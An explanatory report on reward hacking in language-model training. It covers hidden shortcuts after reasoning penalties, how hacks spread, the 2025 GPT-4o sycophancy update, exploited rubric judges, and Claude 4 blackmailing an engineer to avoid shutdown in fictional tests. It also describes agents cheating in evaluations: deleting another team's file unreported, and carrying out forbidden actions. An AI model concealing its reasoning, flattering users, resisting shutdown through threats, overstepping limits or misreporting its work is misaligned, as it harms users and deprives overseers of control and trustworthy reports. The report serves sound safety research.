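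A developer might penalise the bad reasoning directly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that did this. The run was not part of any production model, and its reward depended partly on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80.

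In a similar run where the reward no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate. This suggests that the penalty had made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. The evidence is only one small run, but as in the software example, the overseer could penalise only what it saw, so training changed the model's behaviour less than what it revealed about that behaviour.

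Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that whenever a monitor misses enough violations for rule-breaking to increase reward on average, training favours the violations that escape detection.

### Whether learned hacks spread

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues favour the view that a model that learns to exploit one kind of feedback may become more inclined to cheat in general, rather than just picking up a habit specific to that feedback. They suggest that the model can learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this lesson carries over to other tasks and evaluators.

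Several experiments have found that bad behaviour learned in one setting can spread to others. The harmful habits in Williams and colleagues' study carried over to other topics within the same scenario, and often to other scenarios. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tests this more directly, by fine-tuning models on examples of reward hacking that caused only minor harm. This raised the rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking caused serious harm. Fine-tuning on tasks without any oversight also raised the rate of hacking that required the model to evade oversight, from 23% to 50%. The effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

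The tasks in this test were synthetic and similar in structure, so the models may have learned to solve a particular type of puzzle. Several widely used models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.0, hacked more than half of the hardest tasks without any fine-tuning, which suggests that the tasks make hacking likely. The fine-tuned models also learned from ready-made examples of hacking, whereas in RLHF a policy has to discover a hack before training can reinforce it.

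Another experiment came closer to ordinary training by using coding tasks from a real production process. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents about reward hacking, then trained it on the coding tasks with reinforcement learning. As soon as the model was hacking in more than about 2% of its attempts, its misalignment scores began to rise on all six evaluations, none of which was used in training. The researchers compared this run with one on the same tasks in which they discouraged hacking. Because the documents had already taught the model about reward hacking, the experiment is better evidence of what happens once a model learns to hack than of how often models learn to hack unaided.

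Other evidence points to a weaker effect. Williams and colleagues cite work by Denison and others, who trained models on a sequence of increasingly serious ways to game a reward, beginning with sycophancy. Some models then tampered with their own reward, but very rarely, even though the researchers had designed the sequence to lead there. How far a hack spreads probably depends on how similar the new task is and on what else the model has learned about hacking. Wang and colleagues also discuss strategic compliance, in which a model behaves well during training so that training won't change how it behaves later.

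## Reward signals in released systems

Raters' preferences are now one reward among several in the training of commercial chatbots. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained GPT-4o, the model used in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI first tuned the pretrained model on good responses written by people or existing models. It then used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's written principles for its models), and whether users liked them. The weight given to each reward shapes the finished model, and OpenAI calls the choice of rewards a difficult question.

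Anthropic also combines several methods. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mentions chat data for RLHF, example conversations, reinforcement learning in a range of simulated environments, and synthetic documents about Claude's constitution. The constitution, published as *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026).

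For mathematics and code, automatic checks have largely replaced reward models trained on human comparisons. Baldo and colleagues explain that a policy can train against such checks for much longer before it starts to exploit them. For open-ended tasks, they cite DeepSeek and the developers of Kimi among those who use rubrics, lists of criteria that an AI judge checks each response against. They argue that preference models are still valuable for qualities that nobody can fully write down.

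### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It often tested many small changes to the training process separately, combined them in one model and evaluated the result. The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

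OpenAI considered the clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the primary reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the reward from clicks scores the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. If the primary reward has weight $w$ and the clicks have weight $1-w$, the candid reply's lead is

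$$w \times 1 - (1-w)\times 1.5$$

With $w = 0.7$, the lead is 0.25. If the reference policy writes both replies equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy is candid 92% of the time. Suppose three separate changes to training each lower $w$ by 0.05. Any one of them alone leaves the policy candid 78% of the time, which might seem like a small drop. All three together reduce $w$ to 0.55, leaving the policy candid only 22% of the time. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so the real shift may have been quite different.

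The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

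### Why the release checks missed it

OpenAI had run four kinds of check before the release:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers in high-stakes situations | No problem reported |
| A/B test | Clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
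| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to get better ratings. A good result was therefore likely whether the replies had become more helpful or only more flattering. Testing more users would have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, but it wouldn't have shown which of the two had happened. The side-by-side preferences had much the same weakness, since they also recorded what people liked at the time.

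The offline and safety evaluations, by contrast, failed because none of them tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made them part of its release process. The safety evaluations focused mainly on users who meant harm, but a sycophantic model can harm someone who asks in good faith.

The expert testers were therefore the only check that was both independent of the clicks and broad enough to detect a change in the model's character. They hadn't been told to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions, despite good results everywhere else. It released the model because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

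All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, published a week after the release. OpenAI wrote that the changes "may have" contributed and didn't report any training runs without the clicks, so the account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks. They are a plausible cause, because a small preference for agreement can grow in training and models readily learned to please simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

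OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even when the A/B test looks good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. These changes address the right problem, because they allow checks that don't depend on user clicks to stop a release.

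OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, offered a less convincing remedy. OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help where people eventually discover that advice was bad, but it would help less in a personal quarrel, where they may never find out. OpenAI also promised a choice of default personalities, arguing that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users. That would serve people who want different tones, but a user who picks the most supportive personality may still need to hear that they are wrong.

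### How a released model shapes its own feedback

Users can rate only the replies that the current model writes. If the model almost always agrees with them, few of the ratings are for candid replies, and a reward fitted to them is based on little evidence about how people would react to candour. A thumbs-up also shows only that a user liked a reply, not whether they would have preferred a more candid one.

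The mix of users who give feedback can also change. Suppose that 60% of users prefer agreeable replies and 40% prefer candid ones, and that the model mostly agrees. After each update, 5% of the remaining users in the first group and 15% in the second stop giving feedback. After five updates, the first group makes up 72% of those who still give it, even though no user's preference has changed. A developer who trained on this feedback would see growing support for agreement and might reinforce the behaviour that drove the others away. OpenAI's two posts contain no data on who stops giving feedback, so it is unclear how strong this effect is in practice.

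People also find new uses for a model after its release. OpenAI observed that many users had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year earlier and hadn't made a primary focus. A reward that works well for coding questions may work badly for someone deciding whether to leave their partner, and pre-release tests may include few such conversations.

A model's outputs can also reach its successor more directly. OpenAI uses responses from existing models in supervised fine-tuning, so a new model can acquire their habits before any reward is involved. Published research can also feed back into training. For experiments using Anthropic's blackmail test, Kutasov and colleagues chose models that Anthropic had pretrained before publishing the test, because later models might have been trained on descriptions of it.

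Developers can also use feedback on a released model to correct mistakes, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Within two days, OpenAI concluded from the full user base's usage data and feedback that something was wrong. It didn't explain why feedback was good in the A/B test but bad after the release. One possible reason is that people began to describe the problem in words, which carry much more information than clicks.

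### AI judges and rubrics

Many of these problems come from relying on people's immediate reactions, which is one reason to use an AI judge instead. A judge can grade far more responses than human raters can, and it has no feelings for a policy to flatter. But in their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues point out that the policy then learns to satisfy another model's approximation of what people want, including that model's blind spots and stylistic preferences.

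In ordinary training, several of a judge's biases act at once and are hard to tell apart. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore plant known biases in a judge and train a policy against it (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Because they know which bias is there, they can identify when the policy starts to exploit it. They study how easily a policy discovers each bias and how much it can gain from it. They also test an AI agent that looks for the start of hacking in training logs.

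Rubrics are meant to make a judge more reliable by replacing one overall verdict with many small ones. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse (2026)* points out that adding up rubric points lets a response make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of ten background facts. A reply that gives all ten facts but doesn't say to call an ambulance scores $10/15$, or 0.67, while one that says to call an ambulance and gives four of the facts scores $9/15$, or 0.60. One alternative is to group criteria so that a response earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

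#### An experiment with two judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge model's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model, in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but took no part in training.

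To follow the hacking over time, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit in the previous 25 training steps:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

| | Weaker judge, medicine | Weaker judge, science | Stronger judge, medicine | Stronger judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
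| Agreement with panel before training | 83% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Exploitation rate | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% | 15–21% | 19–28% |
| Change in overall quality (7-point scale) | −2.26 | −1.65 | −0.95 | −0.31 |

*The last row comes from AI judges who compared responses without seeing the rubric.*

The weaker judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria before training, but by the end of training about two-thirds of the new medical credits were wrong. As with reward models, average accuracy poorly predicts how reliable a judge will be during training. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weaker medical judge to a similar extent. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450.

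The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things that an answer implied but didn't state, and accepted a related point in place of the right one. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

The policy also exploited a weakness in the rubric, which a better judge doesn't fix. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel compared the trained model with the original. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. Training had raised the answers' completeness by 1.07 points on the 7-point scale, but lowered their factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

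Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation based on what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Less than 9% was for being correct or leaving out something undesirable. With those weights, an answer could include everything on the list, fail every check for errors and still score about 0.90. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should contain fairly easily, but they can't anticipate every way an answer might mislead.

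This explanation fits the results, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it by changing the weights. They also trained only one model in each setting and used AI judges to assess quality. Those judges may rate long answers lower than patients or scientists would. That bias could account for some of the fall in overall quality, though the researchers also found more incorrect claims in the longer answers.

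#### Attempts to repair rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. The difference in likelihood shrinks as the policy learns. In all four runs, this measure's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weaker judge, it stopped improving at around the right time to end training. With the stronger judge, it kept improving even though quality without the rubric was lower than before training. The measure can therefore detect a failing judge but not an incomplete rubric.

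*Rubric Dropout (2026)* leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing as the policy trains. To test this, it grades responses to unfamiliar questions with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. It also checks that the policy still improves on the full rubric, because a method could appear to prevent hacking merely by slowing training.

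Dropping criteria makes it harder for a model to rely on a few easy ones, but it can't add criteria missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor (2026)* instead tries to repair defects in the rubrics before training begins. How much such repairs can fix probably depends on the subject. Baldo and colleagues cite research in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated AI responses with a shared rubric, even after calibrating their use of it. Even if a judge applied such a rubric perfectly, someone would still have to choose which psychiatrist's reading it should follow.

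### Training on principles

Anthropic's recent work on written principles followed a failure of its earlier training mix. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that it had mostly failed to cover such situations. Nearly all of the training for good behaviour used ordinary chats, in which the model never acted through tools. In an unfamiliar role, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, where the data includes many stories about AIs that turn on people.

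Two observations support their conclusion. Misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning, whereas a faulty reward should have increased it. And in one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if part of its good behaviour depended on playing the character of Claude.

They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

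| Training examples | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas in which it also reasons about ethics | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much text | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | about 0–1% |

Showing the model the right action barely helped, even though every example resembled the test. Adding good reasons helped far more. The advice in the last row was the most efficient, needing 3 million tokens against about 85 million for the row above. It was also the least like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Much of its effect came from having Claude rewrite each response to fit the constitution; without that step, the rate was 19%.

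Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked even worse than keeping the examples in which the AI behaved well. They think the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations. If so, this is an example of a commercial system's reward model failing on material unlike its training data.

Another approach was to train on synthetic documents about the constitution, together with stories in which AIs behave admirably. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which principles their earlier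 training text had described.

#### Where it failed to generalise

Training on test-like dilemmas improved the test results much more than it improved behaviour in general. It didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, whereas training on advice did. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who trains on a test can no longer use it to learn how the model behaves in general, much as OpenAI learned little from its A/B test of a model trained on clicks.

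Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which compared training methods on a limited set of tests and mostly on smaller models. Advice and constitutional documents can work better than the alternatives and still fail to cover many situations.

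Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. That makes it harder to tell whether a model acts well for the reasons it was taught. Claude also wrote and revised the advice data used in the method, so if Claude misreads the constitution, the next model may learn the misreading.

Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training environments encourage it.

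### Automatic tests and cheating by released models

Such environments often use automatic tests, which check the outcome but not how the model reached it. The US standards agency NIST reviewed old transcripts of AI agents and found cases where agents had passed tests by unintended means. In one kind, which NIST calls solution contamination, the agent uses information it wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates. An automatic check of the final answer gives full credit in such a case. People confirmed each case NIST reported, but NIST acknowledges that its search may have missed others.

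*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often released models cheat on ordinary tasks. As of December 2026, the company had tested 20 models as agents in 25 scenarios, which it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

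| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the gap between the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not for the gap between either of them and the lowest-ranked models.

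Gray Swan measures what agents do, and its results can't separate the possible causes, so the table doesn't rank companies by how well they do RLHF. Raters could contribute to cheating, for instance by rewarding a confident report without checking the work. But an automatic test that measured only free disk space would also have rewarded the agent that deleted the other team's file. An agent might also delete the file because it failed to notice that anyone needed it. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so even within one company something other than its general approach makes a large difference.

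Low rates on ordinary tasks may not carry over to tasks where cheating is more tempting. In its evaluations, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule as cheating. It didn't prompt any model to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that every model cheated on at least some of the cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them. Both models could evidently identify the rule, so teaching it to them again seems unlikely to be enough. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the AI monitor it used to find cheating can miss cases.

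### What developers disclose

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update and Anthropic's account of its training on principles are unusually open, but they cover the list of disclosures that Casper and colleagues proposed in 2023 unevenly:

| Proposed disclosure | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Types of feedback | Names several, including clicks, without their weights | Name several, without their proportions |
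| Selection and training of raters | Not covered | Not covered |
| Selection of examples and quality checks | Not covered | Detailed for synthetic data, not for human feedback |
| How the reward model treats disagreement | Not covered | Not covered |
| Evaluation of the reward model | Not covered | Report that it judged unfamiliar situations poorly |
| Evaluation of the policy | Describes the checks and their results, without figures | Give figures for several tests |
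| Expected failures and plans to correct them | Admits gaps and promises changes | List limitations and open questions |

Neither company wrote its account to satisfy this list, and both publish other documents, such as the system cards in which OpenAI describes its safety testing for major releases. The largest gaps concern the raters and the reward model, where most of the fundamental problems arise. Readers can't learn from these accounts whose preferences the companies collected, how often raters disagreed, or whether the companies settled disagreements by majority vote.

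Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a model's exact rewards might help competitors or users who want to manipulate the model through their clicks. Casper and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and suggested that companies could show sensitive details to auditors in private. An auditor with access to the GPT-4o update could compare the reward weights before and after, retrain a smaller model without the clicks and see whether the sycophancy disappeared. Outsiders can only measure the finished model, as Gray Swan does, and infer what they can about its training.

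OpenAI has promised to announce even small updates and to explain their known limitations. Under this policy, the announcement of the April update would have mentioned the sycophancy only if OpenAI had known about it when it released the model.
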